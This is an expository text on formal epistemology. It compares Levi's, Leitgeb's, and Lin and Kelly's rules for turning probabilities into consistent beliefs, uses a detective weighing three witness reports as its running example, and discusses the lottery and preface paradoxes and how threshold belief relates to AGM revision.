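Even a detective who has calculated all the probabilities may doubt that a fixed threshold turns them into the right beliefs. After the reports about the jacket, the knife and the stranger, her threshold of 80% made her leave out the stranger only because she heard about him last. The probabilities treat the three claims alike:

| Claims that are false | Number of such possibilities | Probability of each |
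|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.756 |
| Exactly one | 3 | 0.076 |
| Exactly two | 3 | 0.006 |
| All three | 1 | 0.0004 |

Isaac Levi, Hannes Leitgeb, and Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly proposed different ways to turn such a list into a set of beliefs. In each, the detective rules out some possibilities and believes whatever is true in all the others, so her beliefs are always consistent and she can combine any of them.

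### Belief as a gamble

In *Gambling with Truth* (1967), Levi treated adding new beliefs as a decision. Someone who cared only about avoiding error would never believe anything new, because suspending judgment carries no risk of error. People take that risk because they also want information.

Suppose that an answer A leaves open a share M(A) of the possibilities, so that its informational value is 1 − M(A). A true answer earns one point, and any answer, true or false, also earns q points for each unit of informational value. The expected score is P(A) + q(1 − M(A)), so the best answer is the one with the highest value of

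P(A) − q × M(A)

Each possibility adds its own part to this total, so she should rule out a possibility h when

P(h) < q × M(h)

Levi called q the person's boldness. It can't be more than 1, or a detailed falsehood could be worth more than a vague truth. He also let M differ between possibilities, since some are more informative than others.

With eight equally informative possibilities and a boldness of 1/2, the detective rules out anything less probable than 1/16, or 0.0625. The possibilities with one false claim survive, so she believes only that at least two of the three claims are true. The scores show why this is the best answer:

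| What she accepts | Probability | Share left open | P − M/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three claims | 0.756 | 1/8 | 0.69 |
| The jacket and the knife | 0.831 | 1/4 | 0.71 |
| At least two of the three | 0.983 | 1/2 | 0.73 |
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

If her boldness were above about 0.60, she would believe all three.

Boldness also limits how improbable her beliefs can be. The possibilities she rules out have a total probability below q, so the conjunction of everything she accepts has a probability above 1 − q. A boldness of 0.2 guarantees a joint confidence of at least 80%, but the rule is more cautious than an 80% threshold. Before the third witness spoke, she was 85% confident of the jacket and the knife together. With a boldness of 0.2 and four possibilities, she would have had to keep any possibility with a probability of at least 5%. Each witness had a 7% chance of being the only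 one who was wrong, which was too high to rule out, so she couldn't have believed both.

In his later work, Levi held that a person treats what she fully believes as certain until she has a good reason to give it up. This can change the detective's verdict. With a boldness of 1/2, she would have accepted the jacket and the knife after two reports. If she then treated them as certain, the only open question would be whether the murderer was a stranger. After the third report she would be 91% confident that he was, so she would end up believing all three claims. If she had heard all the reports before accepting anything, she would believe only that at least two of the claims were true. The order matters because, once she is certain of the first two claims, the third report no longer makes her doubt them, as it should.

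### Accepting a source in advance

Levi didn't think people usually make such calculations when they hear testimony. He distinguished deliberate expansion, in which someone weighs the possible answers, from routine expansion, in which she commits in advance to adding whatever a source reports to her beliefs. People use routine expansion when they read a thermometer or look up a telephone number. They decide to trust the source before they get the report, so they have to judge the risk that the routine will lead them to add a false belief.

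The risk of accepting testimony can be very different before and after the listener hears it. Suppose the Greenland listener decides before the lecture to accept whatever the expert says about armadillos. She gives them a prior probability of 0.001, and he reports them with probability 0.8 if they are there and 0.04 if they aren't. Her decision has only a 4% chance of giving her a false belief, because he probably won't mention armadillos at all. But if he does report them, there is a 98% chance that he is wrong.

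A low overall rate of error therefore doesn't make every report from a source worth believing. The listener could limit her commitment to reports of animals that might plausibly live in Greenland, but then she would be judging in advance how surprising the reports might be.

Routine expansion can also lead a person into contradiction, which deliberate expansion can't, since nobody who wants to avoid error would choose an answer that is certain to be false. Levi saw this as a strength of routine expansion, because a report that conflicts with a full belief can show someone that she has made a mistake. She must then give up the old belief, the report or both, whereas AGM requires her to keep the new information. Levi's account fits ordinary trust in instruments and reference books well, but it is less helpful to a hearer who has several unreliable witnesses and doesn't want to commit herself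 to any of them.

### Beliefs that survive new information

Leitgeb's theory starts from the idea, which he finds in David Hume, that beliefs are stable. As Ted Shear and Branden Fitelson (2018) explain in *Two Approaches to Belief Revision*, his condition is that a person believes X if and only if

P(X | Y) > r, for every Y that is consistent with her beliefs and has a probability above zero

With r = 1/2, a set of beliefs passes exactly when each possibility the person leaves open is more probable than all the ones she rules out put together.

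Believing all three reports passes this test, because the probability that they are all true is 0.756 and the other possibilities total 0.244. Believing only that at least two are true also passes, because each possibility with exactly one false report has a probability of 0.076 and the possibilities ruled out total 0.017.

Keeping the beliefs about the jacket and the knife while suspending judgment about the stranger fails Leitgeb's condition. If the detective learned that at least one of the three claims was false, her confidence that the jacket and knife claims were both true would fall to 31%. The condition therefore excludes the arbitrary choice made under the fixed-threshold rule.

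Leitgeb proved that beliefs meet his condition for some r exactly when they are consistent, include everything that follows from them, and match the Lockean thesis for some threshold t. The detective can believe all three reports with any threshold above 1/2 and up to 0.756. She can instead believe only that at least two are true with any threshold above 0.924 and up to 0.983. No threshold between 0.756 and 0.924 works. With a threshold of 0.8, she would believe every pair of claims but not all three together, although all three follow from the pairs.

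Her 80% threshold was acceptable before the third witness spoke, because she could then believe the jacket and the knife with any threshold above 1/2 and up to 0.853. Now she must either lower it or raise it a good deal, and the stability condition allows either. Someone who thinks the harm from errors determines the threshold will find this hard to accept, because a badly fitting report doesn't change that harm.

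Whether she can believe the reports also depends on which possibilities she distinguishes. Suppose the detective wonders which suit a stranger in another city has drawn from a pack of cards. The possibility in which all three reports are true now divides into four, each with a probability of 0.189. Since this is below 0.244, she can no longer believe all three.

The reason is that she might learn something odd, such as "either the card was a heart and all three reports are true, or at least one report is false". This is consistent with her beliefs, but it would reduce her confidence in the three reports to 44%. Hardly anyone would learn this, and it seems excessive to require beliefs about a murder to survive it.

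### Comparing each possibility with the favourite

Lin and Kelly (2012), in *Propositional Reasoning that Tracks Probabilistic Reasoning*, compare each possibility with the most probable one. If someone demands odds of m to 1, she rules out a possibility H when

P(H) / P(the most probable possibility) < 1/m

In a more general version, the required odds can differ between possibilities, and informative possibilities can get extra weight. Levi mentioned a rule of this kind in 1996 but rejected it because it lacked a justification from decision theory.

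Lin and Kelly motivate their rule with a problem about learning. One lottery ticket has a 1/2 chance of winning, and two others have a 1/4 chance each. Someone with a threshold of 3/4 who combines her beliefs will believe that both weaker tickets will lose, and therefore that the favourite will win. She then learns that the organizers have withdrawn one of the weaker tickets. The favourite's chance rises to 2/3, but she must stop believing that it will win, because the other weaker ticket now has only a 2/3 chance of losing, which is below her threshold.

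She could avoid this by using different thresholds for different propositions, but then she may not believe that a ticket will lose even though she would believe it after learning whether or not another ticket had won, whatever the answer. With three or more tickets, every choice of thresholds below 1 leads to at least one of these two problems.

A rule based on odds avoids both. When the person learns a fact, she rules out the possibilities that conflict with it, but the odds among the rest stay the same. So she can rank the possibilities once, use the ranking to revise her beliefs, and reach the same beliefs as if she had updated the probabilities first. Lin and Kelly call this "tracking". With three possibilities and one standard of odds, there are only nineteen rankings, so a ranking is much easier to remember than exact probabilities.

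The detective's conclusion depends on the odds she demands. Suppose she demands 11 to 1. After two reports, it is 12 times as probable that both the jacket and the knife are real as that only the jacket is, or that only the knife is. She rules out these two alternatives, along with the far less probable one that both witnesses are wrong, so she believes in the jacket and the knife.

After the report about the stranger, the possibility that all three claims are true is only 10 times as probable as each possibility with one false claim, and 133 times as probable as each possibility with two. She now believes only that at least two of the three are true. She no longer believes the claim about the jacket or the one about the knife, although she is still 91% confident of each. If she had required a ratio of only 9 to 1, she would believe all three claims.

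(The odds changed because her list of possibilities doesn't include what the witnesses would say. To plan for the third report with a ranking, she would have to divide each possibility according to whether the witness makes it.)

This verdict seems better than leaving out the stranger, since it treats equally well-supported claims the same way. But it is less useful, because a detective who believes that at least two of three claims are true doesn't know which suspect to look for.

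The card in another city makes no difference to this rule, since it divides every possibility in the same proportions. But a question that bears on the case can matter. Suppose the detective demands 13 to 1 and has heard only the first two witnesses. If she is wondering only about the jacket and the knife, the ratio is only 12 to 1, so she doesn't believe both claims. If she also wonders whether the murderer was a stranger, the most probable possibility is that there were a jacket and a knife but no stranger. It is 13.3 times as probable as the strongest rival in which the jacket or the knife is missing. She therefore believes both claims, though she has no new evidence and her confidence that both are true is still 85%.

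The rule can also require belief in something very improbable. Suppose one person holds 11 tickets in a lottery and 1,000 other people hold one each. The person with 11 tickets is 11 times as likely to win as anyone else, so someone who requires a ratio of 10 to 1 must believe that this person will win, although the chance is only 1.1%. Shear and Fitelson attribute this to the requirement that beliefs always be consistent and include whatever follows from them. Levi's rule does better in this example. If the possibilities are equally informative and boldness is set at 1/2, the rule leads to suspending judgment, because each of the other ticket holders has almost an average chance of winning.

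### What happens to the lottery and the preface

All three approaches avoid the lottery paradox. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, every ticket is equally likely to win, so neither Levi's rule nor Lin and Kelly's rules out any ticket. Leitgeb's condition gives the same result, because any ticket that remained would be no more probable than one that had been ruled out. A person asking which ticket will win therefore doesn't believe that any particular ticket will lose.

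If she asks only whether ticket 7 will win, there are two possibilities, with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.999. All three approaches then allow her to believe that it will lose (Levi's does unless her boldness is tiny). Lin and Kelly accept that belief is relative to a question. A detective might believe that the butler is innocent when she considers only him, but not when she considers which of 1,000 guests is guilty. This is odd, but less odd than believing that every guest is innocent when one of them must be guilty.

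The preface is harder. Take the book with 300 independent claims, each with a probability of 0.99. The author might distinguish every combination of true and false claims, or she might distinguish only how many mistakes there are. With equally informative possibilities, the strongest thing she can believe about her book is:

| Rule | If she distinguishes every combination | If she distinguishes only the number of mistakes |
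|---|---|---|
| Levi, boldness 1/2 | At most 44 mistakes | At most 9 mistakes |
| Leitgeb, r = 1/2 | At least one claim is true | At most 6 mistakes |
| Lin and Kelly, 11 to 1 | No mistakes | At most 7 mistakes |

The middle column contains two bad results. Leitgeb's condition stops the author from believing any of her claims, because the book could contain mistakes in so many ways that their total probability always exceeds that of a single combination. Lin and Kelly's rule leads her to believe that the whole book is correct, though the chance of this is only 5%. A book without mistakes is 99 times as probable as one with a mistake only in, say, claim 17, so she rules out each such book separately.

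The answers in the last column are sensible, and an author could use them to judge how reliable her book is. But she can't use that division to decide whether to believe a particular claim, since the number of mistakes doesn't determine where they are. Foley's threshold lets her believe each claim and also believe that the book contains a mistake, but none of these approaches does.

These problems are small for a few reports about one murder, but they grow with the number of reports, as they did for the joint test.

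### Threshold belief and AGM

Levi's, Leitgeb's, and Lin and Kelly's proposals share AGM's requirement that beliefs be consistent and closed under logic. Shear and Fitelson asked how much of AGM survives without that requirement, if a person simply believes each proposition that reaches a threshold. After she learns E, she believes X if and only if P(X | E) ≥ t. They found that this rule always meets three of AGM's six basic postulates and can break the other three:

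| Postulate | Under the threshold rule |
|---|---|
| Success: she believes what she has learned | Always holds |
| Inclusion: her new beliefs all follow from her old beliefs plus what she has learned | Always holds |
| Extensionality: logically equivalent information has the same effect | Always holds |
| Closure: she believes whatever follows from her beliefs | Can fail when t is below 1 |
| Consistency: her beliefs don't contradict one another, unless what she learned is itself a contradiction | Can fail when t is below 1 |
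| Preservation: she keeps all her old beliefs if what she has learned is consistent with them | Can fail when t is below 1 |

With a threshold of 1, all six hold, as Peter Gärdenfors had already shown. Success holds at every threshold because P(E | E) is 1. (With testimony, E is the report and not its content.)

Preservation can fail even when a person's beliefs are consistent and closed both before and after she learns something, as in the example of the newcomer's lecture. The listener thinks there is a 30% chance of boar, and the newcomer is right about them 80% of the time. With a threshold of 80%, she believes beforehand that he will report boar if and only if there are some. She has no belief about whether he will report them, so his report doesn't contradict any of her beliefs.

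Under AGM, she must keep her belief that he is right and conclude that there are boar. But once he has reported boar, the probability that he is right is only 63%, so under the threshold rule she must give up that belief. The threshold rule seems correct here, because a report can be consistent with our trust in a source and still be a good reason to trust it less.

Shear and Fitelson make the same point with an urn of ten objects: four black circles, three black squares, two red circles and one red square. Someone with a threshold of 0.85 believes that the object drawn is either black or a circle, which has a probability of 0.9. If she learns that the object is red, that probability falls to 2/3, and she should drop the belief.

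They also found how high the threshold must be for this to happen, assuming that her beliefs are consistent and closed, that she believes X, and that she stops believing X when she learns E.

- If she had already believed E, closure would have made her believe X and E together. Her confidence in X given E would then have been at least t, and she would have kept X. So P(E) < t.
- Since she drops X, P(X | E) < t. Multiplying this by P(E) gives P(X and E) < t².
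- If she had believed that X and E were not both true, her belief in X would have led her to believe that E was false. Then E would have contradicted her beliefs. So P(X and E) > 1 − t.

The last two results can both be true only if 1 − t < t², which means that t must be above (√5 − 1)/2, the inverse of the golden ratio (about 0.618). If t is at or below this value, someone whose beliefs remain consistent and closed will change them just as AGM requires.

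The same number, 0.618, appears when the threshold rule is used without closure. If a person believes both E and X and then learns E, her confidence in X may fall, but never below (2t − 1)/t, where t is the threshold. At t = 0.6, this minimum is 1/3, so she could go from believing X to believing the opposite by learning something she already believed. This can't happen when t is above 0.618, though she may still lose her belief in X. At t = 0.8, for example, her confidence in X could fall to 0.75.

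Shear and Fitelson offer 0.618 as a non-arbitrary threshold. It marks where the logic changes, but that isn't a reason to believe witnesses at 62% confidence. On Easwaran's scoring of true and false beliefs, a threshold of 0.618 means a false belief is about 1.6 times as bad as a true one is good. Most hearers in a murder case would want a higher threshold, and above 0.618 AGM and the threshold rule can conflict. When they conflict over preservation, AGM always leaves the person with more beliefs, so Shear and Fitelson call it the riskier policy.

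Leitgeb combines a threshold with all of AGM's postulates, including preservation, but confidence in a belief may then fall well below the threshold at which the person adopted it. Under his condition, the Greenland listener can believe beforehand, with 80% confidence, that the newcomer will be right. When the newcomer reports boar, she keeps this belief and so accepts the report with 63% confidence, although she was supposed to refuse it.

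Lin and Kelly give up preservation instead. They imagine two friends, Nogot and Havit, at most one of whom owns a Ford. Nogot has shown us car keys, so he probably owns one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability is 0.84 for Nogot, 0.10 for Havit and 0.06 for neither. With an odds threshold of 10 to 1, we rule out "neither" and believe that one of them owns a Ford. If we then learn that Nogot was only pretending, AGM requires us to keep this belief and conclude that Havit owns one. But we believed it mainly because of Nogot, and the odds in favour of Havit are now only 5 to 3, so under Lin and Kelly's rule we suspend judgment.

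They proved that this conflict is unavoidable. If a question has at least three possible answers, no sensible rule can track conditionalization and satisfy both inclusion and preservation. A sensible rule is one that never accepts a contradiction, sometimes accepts a complete answer and sometimes only a partial one, and doesn't abandon an answer as its probability rises towards 1 while the odds among the others stay the same. So anyone who wants her beliefs to track her updates by Bayes' theorem has to give up part of AGM.

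*Four Approaches to Supposition* (Eva, Shear and Fitelson, 2022) defends a looser connection between belief and probability. It uses a version of the Lockean thesis to compare rules for belief with rules for probability when people suppose something to be true. The results support the common view that conditionalization is the probabilistic counterpart of belief revision. The counterpart of updating beliefs for a changed world is imaging, which moves the probability of each excluded possibility to the nearest one that remains.

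*Belief Revision from Probability* (2023) proposes a rule between the simple threshold and AGM. Relative to a question, a person keeps answers in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches the threshold, and rules out the rest. She keeps or rules out equally probable answers together. Under this rule, unlike the simple threshold rule, learning something she already believes can never make her lose another belief. But learning something merely consistent with her beliefs can, so preservation still fails.

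At a threshold of 80%, this rule lets the detective believe the first two reports, about the jacket and the knife, because the probability that both are true is 85%. After the report about the stranger, the most probable answer, that all three are true, has a probability of only 76%, so she can't rule out the three answers in which one claim is false. She then believes only that at least two of the witnesses are right. Lin and Kelly's rule led to the same conclusion at 11 to 1, but the new rule never lets her believe anything less than 80% probable.
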